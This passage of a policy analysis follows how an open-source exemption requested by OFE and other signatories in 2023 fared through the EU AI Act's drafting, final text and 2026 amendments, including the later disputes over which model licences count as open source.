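Catelijne Muller and Maria Rebrean, writing for ALLAI, a Dutch responsible AI organisation, objected to exempting open source components even if the exemption excluded general-purpose models. An unrepresentative dataset, for example, might increase the risk of discrimination if used in a high-risk system. The provider of that system would then need significant effort to comply, if it could comply at all. They concluded that the exemption might make open source components less attractive to European companies, the opposite of its purpose.

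This is a strong objection to the letter. The signatories wanted the hiring software company to meet all the high-risk requirements, but they also accepted the clause under which the volunteer did not have to give it any information. They replied that good developers already document their work, as EleutherAI does. A company can also choose a well-documented model over a poorly documented one, but only if a well-documented model exists for its purpose, and the draft merely encouraged developers to produce such models.

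Ryan Carrier, who runs the certification body ForHumanity, went further, telling Tech Monitor that open source was an "excuse to take no responsibility". He thought that companies with legal duties could not rely on tools that nobody took responsibility for. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the British professional body for computing, replied that transparency is much of what AI safety needs, and that open source culture already provides it. Smith's argument supports a modest legal duty to document, because this would add little work for developers who are already transparent and would mainly affect those who are not.

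### Large companies

An exemption for volunteers could also have benefited large companies. Engler himself named Google and OpenAI among the developers of open models. Gebru and colleagues warned that if the original developer had no duties, large firms could profit from distant applications of their models while avoiding responsibility for those applications.

The signatories could answer that commercial systems would remain covered, but that depended on reading "placed on the market" as standing alone. On the other reading, deleting the sentence would have exempted a company's general-purpose model until someone built it into a regulated system, even if the company sold support for it. Even on the signatories' reading, the draft's list of commercial activities did not clearly cover a company that gave a model away to weaken its competitors and charged for nothing connected with it.

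The draft also did not say which licences were open enough. Muller and Rebrean feared that developers would claim open source status without deserving it, and asked for a strict definition, a separate decision on each duty and a power to intervene if a component became too risky. Their worry proved reasonable when Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. People often called the model open source, although its licence restricted some uses and users.

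Within weeks, Open Future, one of the signatories, had moved towards the critics' position. In its *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), published on 2 May, Zuzanna Warso accepted that the risks of foundation models "cannot be fully addressed at the application level". Nine days later Keller proposed basic requirements for all foundation models, including open ones, with further duties for models that companies sold or deployed at scale. He wanted the safeguards to include risk management and documentation, but not all the obligations in Article 28b. This would have given the hiring software company some of the information it needed and spared EleutherAI the heaviest duties. It was a better proposal than the deletion, but OFE and the other signatories had not asked for it in April.

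## How much of the request reached the final law?

Parliament refused the deletion OFE and its co-signatories had requested. On 11 May 2023 its civil liberties and internal market committees adopted a report that kept the exemption for open source components but, as Open Future noted, still excluded foundation models. The full Parliament endorsed this position on 14 June. Open general-purpose models gained some relief only in the final negotiations that December.

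### Parliament's position

The committees also kept the March draft's exceptions for high-risk systems, banned systems and those with transparency obligations. Paul Keller, analysing the text for Open Future, thought this left "very little room" for open source development. He reasoned that most AI systems either were foundation models or dealt directly with people, so the exemption might cover only components that did nothing by themselves. That is a little too pessimistic, since a model that forecasts electricity demand is not a foundation model and does not deal directly with people, but it was fair for the language and image models that had prompted the letter.

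The text also narrowed the research exclusion so that it no longer covered testing in real-world conditions. Civil society groups had feared that developers would run pilot projects on the public and call them research.

### The July paper

On 26 July six of the eight signatories published a longer paper for the trilogue: Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. OFE and Wikimedia were not among them. The text is in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The six asked the negotiators to:

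- define "AI component", which Parliament had left undefined
- make clear that developing open source components together, and publishing them in repositories, does not bring developers under the Act
- create the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, and have it work with open source developers
- allow limited real-world testing under the research exclusion, so that developers could offer public demonstrations of their models
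- adapt the duties for foundation models to how developers build and use them.

The last request asked for less than the April one. According to Open Future's post of the same title (2023), the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption for open source foundation models". The six accepted basic duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market or in service. They wanted the remaining duties to apply only to models in commercial use or above a threshold that the AI Office would set.

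They also explained better than the April letter why volunteers could not meet some of the duties in Article 28b. These difficulties are a more convincing argument than the 2,464 registrations. A quality management system normally requires an intended final product and staff who know the law. Developers who borrow computing time cannot measure the energy it uses, because only the owner of the machines can. Somebody also has to keep the technical documentation for ten years, and EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers without legal status.

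### The December deal

A compromise text leaked on 7 December 2023, during the last round of talks. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that the Act would largely exempt open source models with public parameters. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

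The deal sorted general-purpose models into two tiers. All providers had to document their models, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also had to test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from attack. At first, this higher tier covered models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The negotiators then exempted open source models in the lower tier from the documentation duties.

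Keller, whose organisation had signed the April letter, thought this last step went too far. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), he argued that good open source projects document their work anyway, so the relief would mainly help developers who did not want to document theirs. An open model could now be less transparent than a closed one. He proposed limiting the exemption to finished systems and relying on the tiers for models.

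Creative Commons' *EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* was more positive, describing the relief as "further breathing room for open source developers". It also said Creative Commons had taken a graduated approach "rather than advocating for blanket exemptions". That is true of the July paper, but in April Creative Commons had asked Parliament to exempt open general-purpose models from Article 28b altogether.

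### The letter and the Act compared

The April letter made only one request. For the other points, the table compares the Act with either the parts of the March draft that the signatories accepted or the research they wanted to protect.

| Subject | What the signatories wanted | What the Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, Article 2(12) | An exemption outside high-risk, banned and transparency-bound uses | An exemption for open source systems outside those uses | Granted |
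| General-purpose models, Article 53(2) | The same exemption for open models | Relief from documentation duties only, and none for models with systemic risk | Partly granted |
| Value chain, Article 25(4) | No duties towards firms that use a developer's work | No such duties for open components, except general-purpose models | Partly granted |
| Research, Article 2(6) and 2(8) | Freedom to publish research models such as Pythia | An exclusion for models made solely for research, and for work before release | Partly granted |
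| Monetised components, recital 103 | Rules for commercial supply, but not for sharing in repositories | No exemption for monetised components, but sharing is not in itself monetisation | Partly granted |

Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts open source systems unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service "as high-risk AI systems" or as systems covered by the articles on bans and transparency. This wording is clearer than the March draft because commercial supply alone does not end the exemption. The law firm Orrick still called the exception "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). That description is reasonable, but the signatories had accepted these limits.

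The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts providers of open general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and information for firms that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the largest companies cannot avoid the duties on their most powerful models by releasing them openly.

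The volunteer whose language model ends up in hiring software would therefore have fairly little to write, if the Act applies to the upload at all. The software company would get the training data summary, but this might not help it much. Creative Commons thought the summary might only need to name a large collection of web pages such as Common Crawl, and the company could not learn from that whether the model associates certain names with poor job performance.

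Pythia, the signatories' main example, fared well under the final law. Training its largest model took about one five-hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold for computing power. Many of its checkpoints probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, since such a model must perform a wide range of tasks competently, and one saved after 512 training steps cannot. Article 53 also does not require models to be registered, so it no longer mattered how many registrations Pythia would have needed.

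EleutherAI could also rely on Article 2(6) if it had made Pythia solely for scientific research, but the open licence raises the same difficulty as under the Council's text. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the July request on this point failed.

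The list of commercial activities that count as monetising a component in the European Commission's *Recital 103* closely follows the March draft. However, the March draft stated that sharing a component in an open repository was not placing it on the market, while the final recital states only that sharing is not in itself monetisation. This change is important for people who publish models for free, because a free model can still be on the market if its provider supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. It therefore remains unclear whether a model is on the market when a volunteer works on it during an employer's time.

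### The value chain and the 2026 amendments

The signatories got less on the value chain than the March draft had offered. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs. Suppliers of open source tools and components are exempt, except for general-purpose models, an exception the March draft did not contain.

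The rule fits badly with Article 53(2), under which the volunteer need not prepare documentation for companies that build on the language model. The volunteer may still have to agree in writing to give information to the company that makes hiring software, which may have downloaded the model without contacting the volunteer. It is unclear whether the volunteer must negotiate with every such company or could attach standard terms to the model.

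The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, made the duty harder to avoid. Article 25(4) now explicitly lists AI models among the things a supplier may provide, and authorities can fine those who breach it. But the amendments postponed the rule until 2 December 2027 for hiring software and other listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

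Parliament and the Council left Articles 2(6), 2(8), 2(12) and 53(2) unchanged but added to the bans in Article 5, from which open source systems are not exempt. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply even if the provider never intended such use, provided the result is foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. This could affect open image generators, whose users can often remove the safeguards. According to the preamble, what a provider must do when people get round the safeguards depends partly on how it released the system, including as open source.

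### Who influenced the outcome

The timing gives little reason to think the April letter produced the relief for open models. Parliament had the request in April but kept the exclusion in both May and June. The Council's position contained no such relief either, so the negotiators must have added it between June and December.

The July paper, which OFE had not signed, was available by then but does not explain the relief well. Its signatories had offered to accept technical documentation for all foundation models, one of the duties the negotiators removed for open ones. The paper more closely matches the two tiers, which Keller called "very similar to what we had proposed".

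More powerful groups also wanted lighter rules. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo (2023), in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*, named the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha as open source AI developers that had criticised the EU's proposals. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments argued that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Self-regulation would have covered closed models too, so the governments were not asking specifically for an open source exemption. But they had votes in the Council, which had to approve the law, and relief for open models would have given them part of what they wanted.

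The idea of exempting open source in some form also predated the letter, since the Legal Affairs Committee had adopted its version in September 2022. OFE's influence is easier to trace through its economic study. The committee cited the study's estimate of €65–95 billion, and the July signatories repeated it, describing it as what open source software generates for EU GDP each year. These citations show that people found the estimate useful, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

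### OFE on the finished law

Ciarán O'Riordan, OFE's senior policy adviser, briefed companies on the Act in a webinar a week after the Council approved it. OpenChain Project (2024), the host, introduced the webinar with the Commission's description of the Act, including its promise of lower burdens for small firms. The introduction did not include an assessment by OFE.

OFE gave more of its own view in *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025). It quoted the exemption in Article 2(12) next to the limit on monetised components in recital 103, and wrote that recitals 102 to 104 "lighten the regulatory regime" for open source, particularly on transparency. It did not discuss Article 53(2), the loss of relief for models with systemic risk, or the value chain. It also did not compare the final law with the 2023 letter, so it is hard to tell from the post whether OFE was satisfied.

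OFE was more concerned with how officials would apply the law. The Commission was overseeing a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. OFE objected that the first two drafts would have required developers to restrict how people used their models, which an open source licence cannot do. The third draft exempted open models from one of these requirements and let developers respond to the other by stating that they had no acceptable use policy. OFE welcomed both changes. It also wanted open source experts to help write the technical standards for the Act, the subject of one of the two panels at its October 2022 meeting.

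### Which models count as open source

Companies have a reason to call their models open once openness brings legal relief. On 10 April 2025, 31 members of Parliament complained to the Commission that "a handful of very large AI companies" were doing so while restricting what people could do with their models. They included Benifei, Voss and Lagodinsky, three of the four people OFE and the others had written to in 2023. Their letter, published as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), gave Meta's Llama models as the example. Meta did not let people use Llama to train other AI systems, and required anyone who built a highly successful product on it to negotiate a special licence.

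The members also objected that such companies withheld code and information about training data, so smaller firms building on the models would struggle to check them for bias or copyright problems. The hiring software company faces the same difficulty, but here the supplier is one of the richest companies in the world.

The Commission addressed the licensing complaint in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a licence counts as open source only if it gives people the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Digital4Planet adds that licences limited to non-commercial use do not qualify, nor do models that people must pay to access. The Llama terms that the members described restrict use, so they would seem to fail this test. Meta would then owe the full documentation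 for those models, even if it called them open source.

The guidelines could do less about training data, because Article 53(2) does not require developers to publish the data to qualify for the exemption. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, set a stricter condition in October 2024. Its Open Source AI Definition requires developers to provide enough "data information" for others to understand the model.

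OpenForum Europe (OFE) supported this definition and gave the example of a user who wants to find and remove unwanted bias. It insisted that a model either is open source or is not, and that degrees of openness would make the test less clear. A yes-or-no test works well for licences, which either grant a right or don't, but it is harder to apply to information about data, which can be more or less complete. OFE itself expected that views on what information is necessary would change. A developer could meet the conditions of Article 53(2) with an open licence and a short summary of the training data, and still not meet the definition that OFE supports.
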